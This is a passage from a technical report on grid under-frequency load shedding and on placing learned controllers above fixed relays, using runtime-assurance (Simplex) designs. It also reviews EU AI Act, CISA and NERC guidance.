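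Their model, like ENTSO-E's, has one frequency for the whole grid. They adjusted it to match the power cut of 9 August 2019, then simulated a summer afternoon with low demand, low inertia and increasing amounts of distributed generation. For 2019, they assumed a true demand of 29.1 GW, meaning all the power customers were using, whoever supplied it.

If small generators ran at 20% of their capacity, the transmission grid had to supply 23.2 GW of demand, but at 60% it had to supply only 11.5 GW. The researchers spread the generators over the stages in proportion to demand. If a relay disconnects customers and generators in those proportions, cutting 1,000 MW of demand relieves the grid of about 800 MW in the first case and 400 MW in the second. To make up for a lost 4 GW, the relays would have to cut about 17% of all demand in the first case and 35% in the second. Disconnecting feeders that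 export power, like those the Vermont researchers left connected, would add to the deficit.

#### Stages that trigger together

Low inertia causes the opposite error, because several stages can trigger before the first takes effect. The Strathclyde researchers calculated the fastest safe fall in frequency much as Jones and colleagues did, by dividing the gap between thresholds by the relay's delay. The first three British thresholds are 0.05 Hz apart, and the Grid Code allows a relay 150 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.33 Hz per second. If a grid whose machines store 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy loses 4 GW of generation, frequency initially falls at 50 × 4 / (2 × 100) = 1 Hz per second, three times the limit.

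In one simulation of that loss, the frequency was falling at 0.88 Hz per second when it reached the relays' threshold. The first two stages triggered together, and then the third and fourth, although three would have been enough. The fourth sent the frequency up at 0.77 Hz per second toward 52 Hz, above which British power stations no longer have to stay connected.

#### Two inexpensive changes

The researchers tested two changes that need no new communication links. The first shortened the relays' delay from 140 to 100 milliseconds. The second moved the relays from the 33 kV network to the 11 kV network, closer to customers, so that wind and solar farms connected at 33 kV would stay on. For each year, they simulated nine combinations of losses and local generation. The table shows how many of the nine ended badly.

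| Result | 33 kV, 140 ms (existing) | 11 kV, 140 ms | 33 kV, 100 ms | 11 kV, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: outside normal operating range | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2019: 52 Hz or higher | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026: outside normal operating range | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 2026: 52 Hz or higher | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Moving the relays made each stage more effective, so fewer stages operated, but it also made frequency overshoot more common. In one case with a 6 GW loss, the existing relays triggered seven stages and cut half of all demand. The relocated relays triggered six stages, and the frequency rose above 52 Hz. Faster relays reduced the overshoot but did little to reduce the number of cases outside the normal range.

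The results for individual cases are less certain than the pattern. Disconnecting a block in the model causes a brief spike in the measured frequency, which can restart the timers of later relays. On a real grid, relays are spread out and the spikes would be smaller, so the simulated relays probably act somewhat late. The 2026 cases were also projections that assumed every generator with an accepted connection would be built.

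The first stage had less than its full effect in two events. In 2019, much of the effect disappeared because small generators went offline. In 2008, only 26 of its 91 relays operated. The frequency stopped falling at 48.795 Hz, so close to the 48.8 Hz threshold that normal measuring error kept the other relays from tripping. That was harmless, and arguably helpful, because the grid didn't need them.

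### How far new settings can go

Defenders of fixed schemes can blame most of these failures on bad settings rather than the principle itself. Engineers can change the thresholds, the steps or the choice of feeders, and the relays will still act alone on local frequency. The strength of this defense depends on the kind of failure.

Retuning a fixed rule works well when its steps are the wrong size or spacing. ENTSO-E found that the national settings then in force overshot after small losses and fell short after large ones, while equal steps of 5% did well on the same grid without wind and solar. In Britain, shortening the relay delay to 100 milliseconds and placing the first stages 0.1 Hz apart would triple the maximum safe rate of frequency fall, to 1 Hz per second. Gordon and colleagues note that Taiwan's scheme already has a 100-millisecond delay. They did not test new step sizes, so a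 full redesign might do better than the table suggests.

New settings only partly solve the problem of feeders that export power. The Iberian expert panel recommended "reverse-power blocking", in which a relay does not trip if its feeder is sending power up to the grid. This rule is local and easy to test, but each blocked feeder leaves its stage with less load, so someone has to measure the shortfall and assign other feeders to the stage. The panel also recommended that operators be able to see power flows and small generators down to the feeder level. According to EPRI, many operators used to check the load behind their relays once a year or less, mostly for the hours of peak demand. Some now review it more often or display it in the control room, and several have redesigned their schemes to be more adaptive.

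A more basic problem is that the data may not exist. Gordon and colleagues found that British network companies lacked a common way of recording small generators, and that operators could not see many of them. Revising a fixed plan more often would not fix errors caused by wrong feeder data.

Relay settings alone cannot help when the frequency falls too fast for any breaker to act, as it did in South Australia. The state's shedding design dated from 2007. In a submission to AEMC, which makes Australia's electricity market rules, South Australia's Department of State Development reported that the state, the operator and the network companies were looking for mechanisms "in addition to, or in place of" UFLS. AEMC later listed the changes since the blackout, which went well beyond relay settings and included new rules on inertia, system strength and emergency frequency control. Even after these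 changes, AEMO's *Separation leading to under-frequency in South Australia* (2023) found that rooftop solar was still making the state's shedding less effective.

New thresholds also can't help when frequency is the wrong thing to measure. In Spain, relays set to trip earlier would only have unloaded the lines sooner. The Iberian panel recommended that defense plans detect and respond to rapid changes in voltage, which requires a second defense alongside the frequency relays. That defense can still be fixed and local, like automatic reactor switching, so the Iberian blackout is a stronger argument against relying on one signal than against simple rules.

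Revision also tends to be slow. The Strathclyde study appeared twenty years after the last major review of Britain's scheme. The researchers wanted quick fixes first and a more thorough redesign after further research. In a March 2026 talk summarized in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, Keith Bell, one of the researchers, was still recommending that Great Britain make sure its defense plans are adequate.

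## Where a learned controller can stand in the defenses

A learned controller can be useful without replacing the relays. Engineers can use learning months before an emergency to choose the relay settings, or during the day to arm loads while the relays decide when to trip. They can also let a learned controller act first and keep the fixed relays unchanged as a backup, or remove the relays and rely on the learned controller alone. The table compares these four arrangements.

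| Arrangement | What the operator has to trust | Learned part is wrong | Learned part is silent | Learned part is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning chooses settings offline | The simulations that check the settings | All relays hold poor settings, unless the check finds the error | The old settings stay | The settings lag behind changes in the grid |
| Learning arms loads, relays decide | The load forecast, and the limits on what the link can change | Stages cut too much or too little | Relays keep their last arming | The arming suits an earlier hour |
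| Learned controller acts first, fixed relays beneath | The separation between the two, and a cap on what the controller can shed | Too little shed: the relays add more. Too much: the relays cannot help | The relays act alone | Both may shed for the same loss |
| Learned controller replaces the relays | The controller, its inputs and the simulator that trained it | Nothing corrects it | Frequency keeps falling | Generators may disconnect first |

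### Learning that stops short of the trip decision

Offline learning produces a list of thresholds, stages and feeders. Engineers can test that list in the same simulations as any other plan, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network drew it up. Sigrist's use of data mining to pick scenarios for the Canary Islands is an example of offline learning.

The weak point is using the same simulator to train the program and check its answers. A program that searches thousands of settings is good at finding ones that work only because of the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator assumes that relays take 100 milliseconds, and the program places two thresholds 0.05 Hz apart. In the simulator, the stages trigger one at a time as long as the frequency falls no faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If the real delay is 150 milliseconds, that limit is 0.33 Hz per second. Testing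 the settings in a second model with more pessimistic assumptions would reveal this error, and engineers have months to do it.

Arming brings the learned part closer to the emergency, because it requires a forecast of how much load each feeder will carry in the next hour. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already uses machine learning for related work. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that give operators insights and recommendations in real time, so a person decides whether to act on them.

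The staged relays tolerate moderate forecast errors. If a forecast overstates the load on every feeder by 25%, each stage meant to shed 5% of load sheds only 4%, and a 20% deficit triggers five stages instead of four. All the stages together shed 32% of load instead of 40%, which is still above the 25% that NERC requires planners to cover.

Two failures are worse. The first is a badly wrong forecast, which could arm almost nothing or arm feeders that export power. Operators can guard against this by keeping a core of stages permanently armed and letting the forecast adjust only the rest. The second is a failure of the link to the control center. Suppose solar panels supply 40% of the demand behind the feeders at noon, so the control center arms 1.67 times as many feeders. If the link then fails, those feeders stay armed, and by evening each stage would shed 8.3% of demand instead of 5%. If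 one stage tripped after a 5% loss of generation, it would leave a 3.3% surplus. A relay that returns to a default arming after a few hours without an update would limit the damage.

### Runtime assurance

In software engineering, runtime assurance means running a complex controller under the supervision of a simpler system that can take over. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave the best-known early statement of the idea in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). He examined how software's reliability depends on its complexity and the resources available to develop it, and questioned the widely held belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust.

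A simple formula shows how that belief can fail. Suppose the chance that a controller fails in an emergency is

chance of failure = 0.05 × complexity / effort

and a team has 10 units of effort to spend. The numbers are only illustrative. The last column assumes that the controllers fail independently and, in the last row, that the backup always takes over when it should.

| Design | Effort | Chance that each fails | Chance that the whole fails |
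|---|---|---|---|
| One controller of complexity 10 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Three different controllers of complexity 10, majority vote | 3.3 each | 15% | 6.1% |
| One controller of complexity 10, with a backup of complexity 1 | 8 and 2 | 6.25% and 2.5% | 0.16% |

Three complex controllers do worse than one because each gets only a third of the effort. A simple backup takes little effort to get right, which leaves most of it for the complex controller.

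The Simplex architecture is based on this idea. It has an advanced controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The baseline can be much cruder than the controller it backs up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental: the two controllers need not offer the same functions, and the learned one keeps its authority only while the runtime checks pass.

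The hard part is timing, because the decision module has to switch to the baseline while the baseline can still keep the system safe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching rule from a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that marks off a region of safe states and proves that the system never leaves it while the baseline is in control. The decision module has to switch before the advanced controller can take the system out of that region.

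Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run on its own generation. The advanced controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They report that the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural controller, and that the module did not switch earlier than necessary. A microgrid is far smaller than a national grid, but this is a working example of a learned power controller with a proven fallback.

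Fixed relays beneath a learned controller are a simpler version of the same design. A relay set to 49.0 Hz is both the monitor and the baseline controller, and it can open its breaker whether or not the learned controller has acted. The design therefore needs no switch between the two controllers, which removes a component that could fail.

If the learned controller can only disconnect load, the relays also start on time whatever it does. It cannot enlarge a deficit unless it disconnects a feeder that exports power. In a model with a single frequency, the frequency then falls no faster than it would without the controller, and the simulations engineers ran for the relays remain a fair guide. This does not hold for a controller that also adjusts power stations, like the one Lai and colleagues trained, because a wrong command could deepen the shortage.

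### What the relays need in order to take over

A baseline controller can take over only if it can detect the problem, can act on it, and still has something to act with. For load shedding, this means four conditions must hold.

The relay needs its own frequency measurement. If it took its reading from the data network that feeds the learned controller, one failed switch or clock could disable both. The European rule on where a relay draws its power already comes close to requiring this.

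It also needs its own path to the breaker, with an output contact wired directly to the trip coil. The two layers will still share the breaker, the coil and usually the battery, but shared software is a greater risk. Modern feeder relays can both run the under-frequency function and accept remote commands. If the learned controller sends its commands through the same relay, a programming fault in that relay model could stop both layers wherever it is used.

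The learned controller must not be able to change or block the relay. It therefore must not have access to the relay's thresholds, delays or blocking voltage, or be able to reconnect feeders that a relay has opened. As with remote monitoring, the link between the controller and the relay should only carry reports out of the relay.

Finally, the learned controller must not already have shed the load that the relays are meant to disconnect. This is easy to miss, because every relay could pass its test and still have no load left to disconnect.

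### A plan with 15 points already gone

Suppose a fixed plan covers 45% of load, and a learned controller has already shed 15%, all from feeders in that plan. The relays then have at most 30 points left to shed, and fewer if some relays have failed or solar panels supply part of the demand. If shedding the remaining feeders removed only three quarters of their nominal load, the relays could cover a deficit of 22.5 points, which is below NERC's 25%.

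Whether the missing 15 percentage points matter depends on why the controller shed them. The table assumes the plan delivers its full load. All figures are percentages of the original load.

| What happened | Deficit left for the relays | Load left in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid loses 40%; controller sheds 15% from the plan | 25 | 30 | Covered |
| Grid loses 40%; controller sheds 15% from other feeders | 25 | 45 | Covered, with 20 to spare |
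| Controller sheds 15% by mistake, generators cut back to match, then the grid loses 40% | 40 | 30 | 10 short |
| Same mistake, but from other feeders | 40 | 45 | Covered |

In the first row, the learned controller only sheds early some of the load that the relays would have shed, and the two layers together still shed up to 45%. The harm comes in the third row, where the 15 points relieved no shortage. With 10 points of the shortage uncovered and H = 5 s, the frequency would keep falling at 0.5 Hz per second after the last relay had operated.

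It also matters which stages the controller drew on. Suppose the plan has nine stages of 5%, set 0.1 Hz apart from 49.0 down to 48.2 Hz, and the relays respond to the 25-point deficit in the first row. If the controller had already disconnected all the load in the three lowest stages, the frequency stops falling at about 48.56 Hz. If it had disconnected the three highest stages instead, no relay disconnects anything until 48.7 Hz, and the frequency stops falling at about 48.26 Hz.

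The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the learned controller its own feeders outside the plan. That may be difficult, because hospitals and other priority customers are off limits and some feeders export power. Alternatively, the two layers can overlap, and the fixed plan can be tested as if the controller had already shed everything it can reach. In this example, the remaining 30 points would have to pass the test on their own.

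### Mistakes that relays cannot correct

Under-frequency relays can make up for a learned controller that sheds too little. By the European figures used earlier, reserves and the drop in motor demand hold the frequency above 49.0 Hz if the remaining deficit is below about 2.7% of load, and operators then have minutes to deal with it. If the deficit is larger, the relays start to disconnect load.

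Fixed load-shedding relays cannot make up for a controller that sheds too much load. If the controller disconnected 15% of load on a healthy 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 5 s, frequency would rise at 0.75 Hz per second and, unless something slowed it, pass 51.5 Hz after two seconds. The nearest fixed remedy is to reconnect load automatically, but the relays that do so in western North America restore at most 5.1% of load.

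A learned controller therefore needs a small cap on how much load it can shed. ENTSO-E's engineers treated 50.2 Hz as the highest acceptable frequency after shedding. When Europe's load is 440 GW, its reserves can absorb a surplus of 0.7% of load, and motors take another 0.4% as the frequency rises by 0.2 Hz. The controller could thus wrongly shed about 1.1% of load without breaching the limit, or about 1.8% when the load is 220 GW.

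An operator who wants the controller to shed more can add a local check, for example a device that lets a learned trip command through only if the frequency at that substation is below 49.5 Hz. This prevents false trips on a healthy grid and adds little delay. With a 30% deficit and H = 2 s, the frequency reaches 49.5 Hz after 0.13 seconds, and on a large grid a central controller's command would probably take longer than that to arrive. The check does not stop the controller from shedding 15% for a 2% loss, so a cap is still necessary.

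A learned controller can also cause too much load to be shed if its command arrives late. Suppose the grid loses 15% of its generation with H = 5 s. The nine-stage relays shed 15% of the load and stop the fall at about 48.76 Hz, a little under two seconds after the loss. If the learned controller's command to shed 15% from other feeders arrives just afterwards, the grid has a 15% surplus and the frequency could pass 51.5 Hz within four seconds. A local device can prevent this by refusing new commands from the learned controller once the frequency has fallen below 49.0 Hz. The learned controller must not be able to block the local device or the relays.

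Some overlap is acceptable in a fast collapse. In the earlier case with a 30% deficit and H = 2 s, the first 8% relay stage triggers just before a central controller with a 300-millisecond delay disconnects its 30%. The total cut is 38%, less than the 48% that the fixed plan cuts on its own.

After an emergency, someone has to decide when the learned controller may act again. According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the baseline controller in a traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their design can return control to the neural controller and retrain it while the system runs. They tested it on systems that included a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, which lose much of their usefulness if they stay on the baseline controller. Returning control is less urgent on a grid that has just shed load, because operators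 restore customers over minutes or hours and can reinstate the learned controller by hand. Retraining the controller in service would also mean that the tests it had passed no longer applied.

### Could a learned controller earn the last place?

Some researchers think that the fallback need not be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks made while the system runs can replace advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. They avoid requiring that proof because neural networks and model predictive control often work well but are hard to verify beforehand. They prove that the architecture is safe without knowing how either the main controller or the baseline works internally. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks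 sometimes gave unsafe commands.

If that result carried over to power grids, a neural network could serve as the last line of defense, and there are good reasons to want one. Fixed relays disconnect feeders that export power, and in Spain in 2025 they responded to frequency while the grid was failing because of voltage. A controller that could use both signals might have done better. A learned replacement would only have to improve on the relays' actual record, which includes the 2016 South Australia blackout.

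To approve a command, a checker has to predict where the command will take the system. This is harder for a collapsing grid than for an aircraft, because the grid's state is uncertain, while an aircraft's position and speed can be measured and engineers know its dynamics well. A checker with a wrong model could approve a wrong command, so adding a checker moves the trust from the controller to the checker and its model.

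The design also needs a fallback for when the checker rejects a command. A fallback that the checker approved a second earlier, before the grid lost 30% of its generation, may no longer be safe. The fallback would have to work for any loss up to some limit without an estimate of that loss. A staged frequency plan is the simplest known rule that does this, so the checked design would probably end up including the equivalent of fixed relays.

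A more promising approach is to limit what the learned controller can do and prove that the limit holds. Suppose a small neural network at each substation reads only local frequency, its rate of change and voltage. Engineers might prove that, for every possible input, the network sheds at least as much load as the fixed relay plan it replaces, and at most 5 percentage points more. It could then shed load sooner when frequency falls steeply. Formal verifiers can handle networks of that size, and operators could judge the result much as they judge a settings sheet.

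Such a network could reasonably serve as the last defense. It is unclear what it would add, though, because the timer relay designed by Jones and colleagues already sheds more load when frequency falls steeply, using a rule that fits on a page. The gains that need learning, such as choosing where to shed load or responding to voltage, depend on many inputs and wide freedom to act, which make a proof difficult.

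### Rules and guidance in force

No known rule in Europe or North America forbids using a learned controller for load shedding. The EU's AI Act addresses the question most directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The term now covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers people or property. A system used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimization does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

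The high-risk rules for electricity apply from 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that date is fixed whether or not the technical standards are ready. European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A system in use before the deadline stays outside the rules unless its maker significantly changes the design, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Whether a learned controller already in use stays outside the rules could depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

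The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) counts a system as a "safety component" only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or damage. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that the operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The guidelines are a draft, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

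The electricity examples from the European Commission do not include a load-shedding controller, so its status is a matter of inference:

- A learned controller that opens breakers, with or without relays beneath it, probably counts as a safety component, because load shedding protects turbines and other equipment from damage. A maker could argue that it mainly protects the supply of power, which the draft treats as a weaker ground.
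- Automatic arming probably counts too. One of the six safety functions that McCann FitzGerald lists is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.
- A forecast of demand does not count where separate systems handle the core safety functions, which is one of the Commission's own examples.
- A program that proposes settings offline, for engineers to check, probably falls outside as well.

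In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on using AI in the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies tell operators to ask first whether an established technology already meets the need. If operators do use AI, the agencies advise them to make sure the process can revert to conventional automation or manual control, to set thresholds at which it does so, and to plan for the new failures the AI system introduces, including how to bypass it.

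A learned controller above fixed relays fits those recommendations well. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access into it, which resembles the one-way condition for the relays.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice is harder to apply to load shedding, because a person can approve settings or review the arming but cannot approve a trip command in the 0.4 seconds that a fast collapse allows. Taken strictly, the advice leaves little room for learned trip decisions at that speed. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. All of this guidance is voluntary.

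NERC has written about AI mainly as an aid to operators and planners. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, focuses on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes. NERC has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, a utility trade group, the paper opens with the rapid growth in research and products and the increasing complexity of running the grid. Neither document is a reliability standard.

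The binding limits in North America come from standards that were not written for AI. A central learned controller that trips load would probably count as a remedial action scheme. Such schemes must pass a test for false operation, which directly affects how much load the controller may disconnect.
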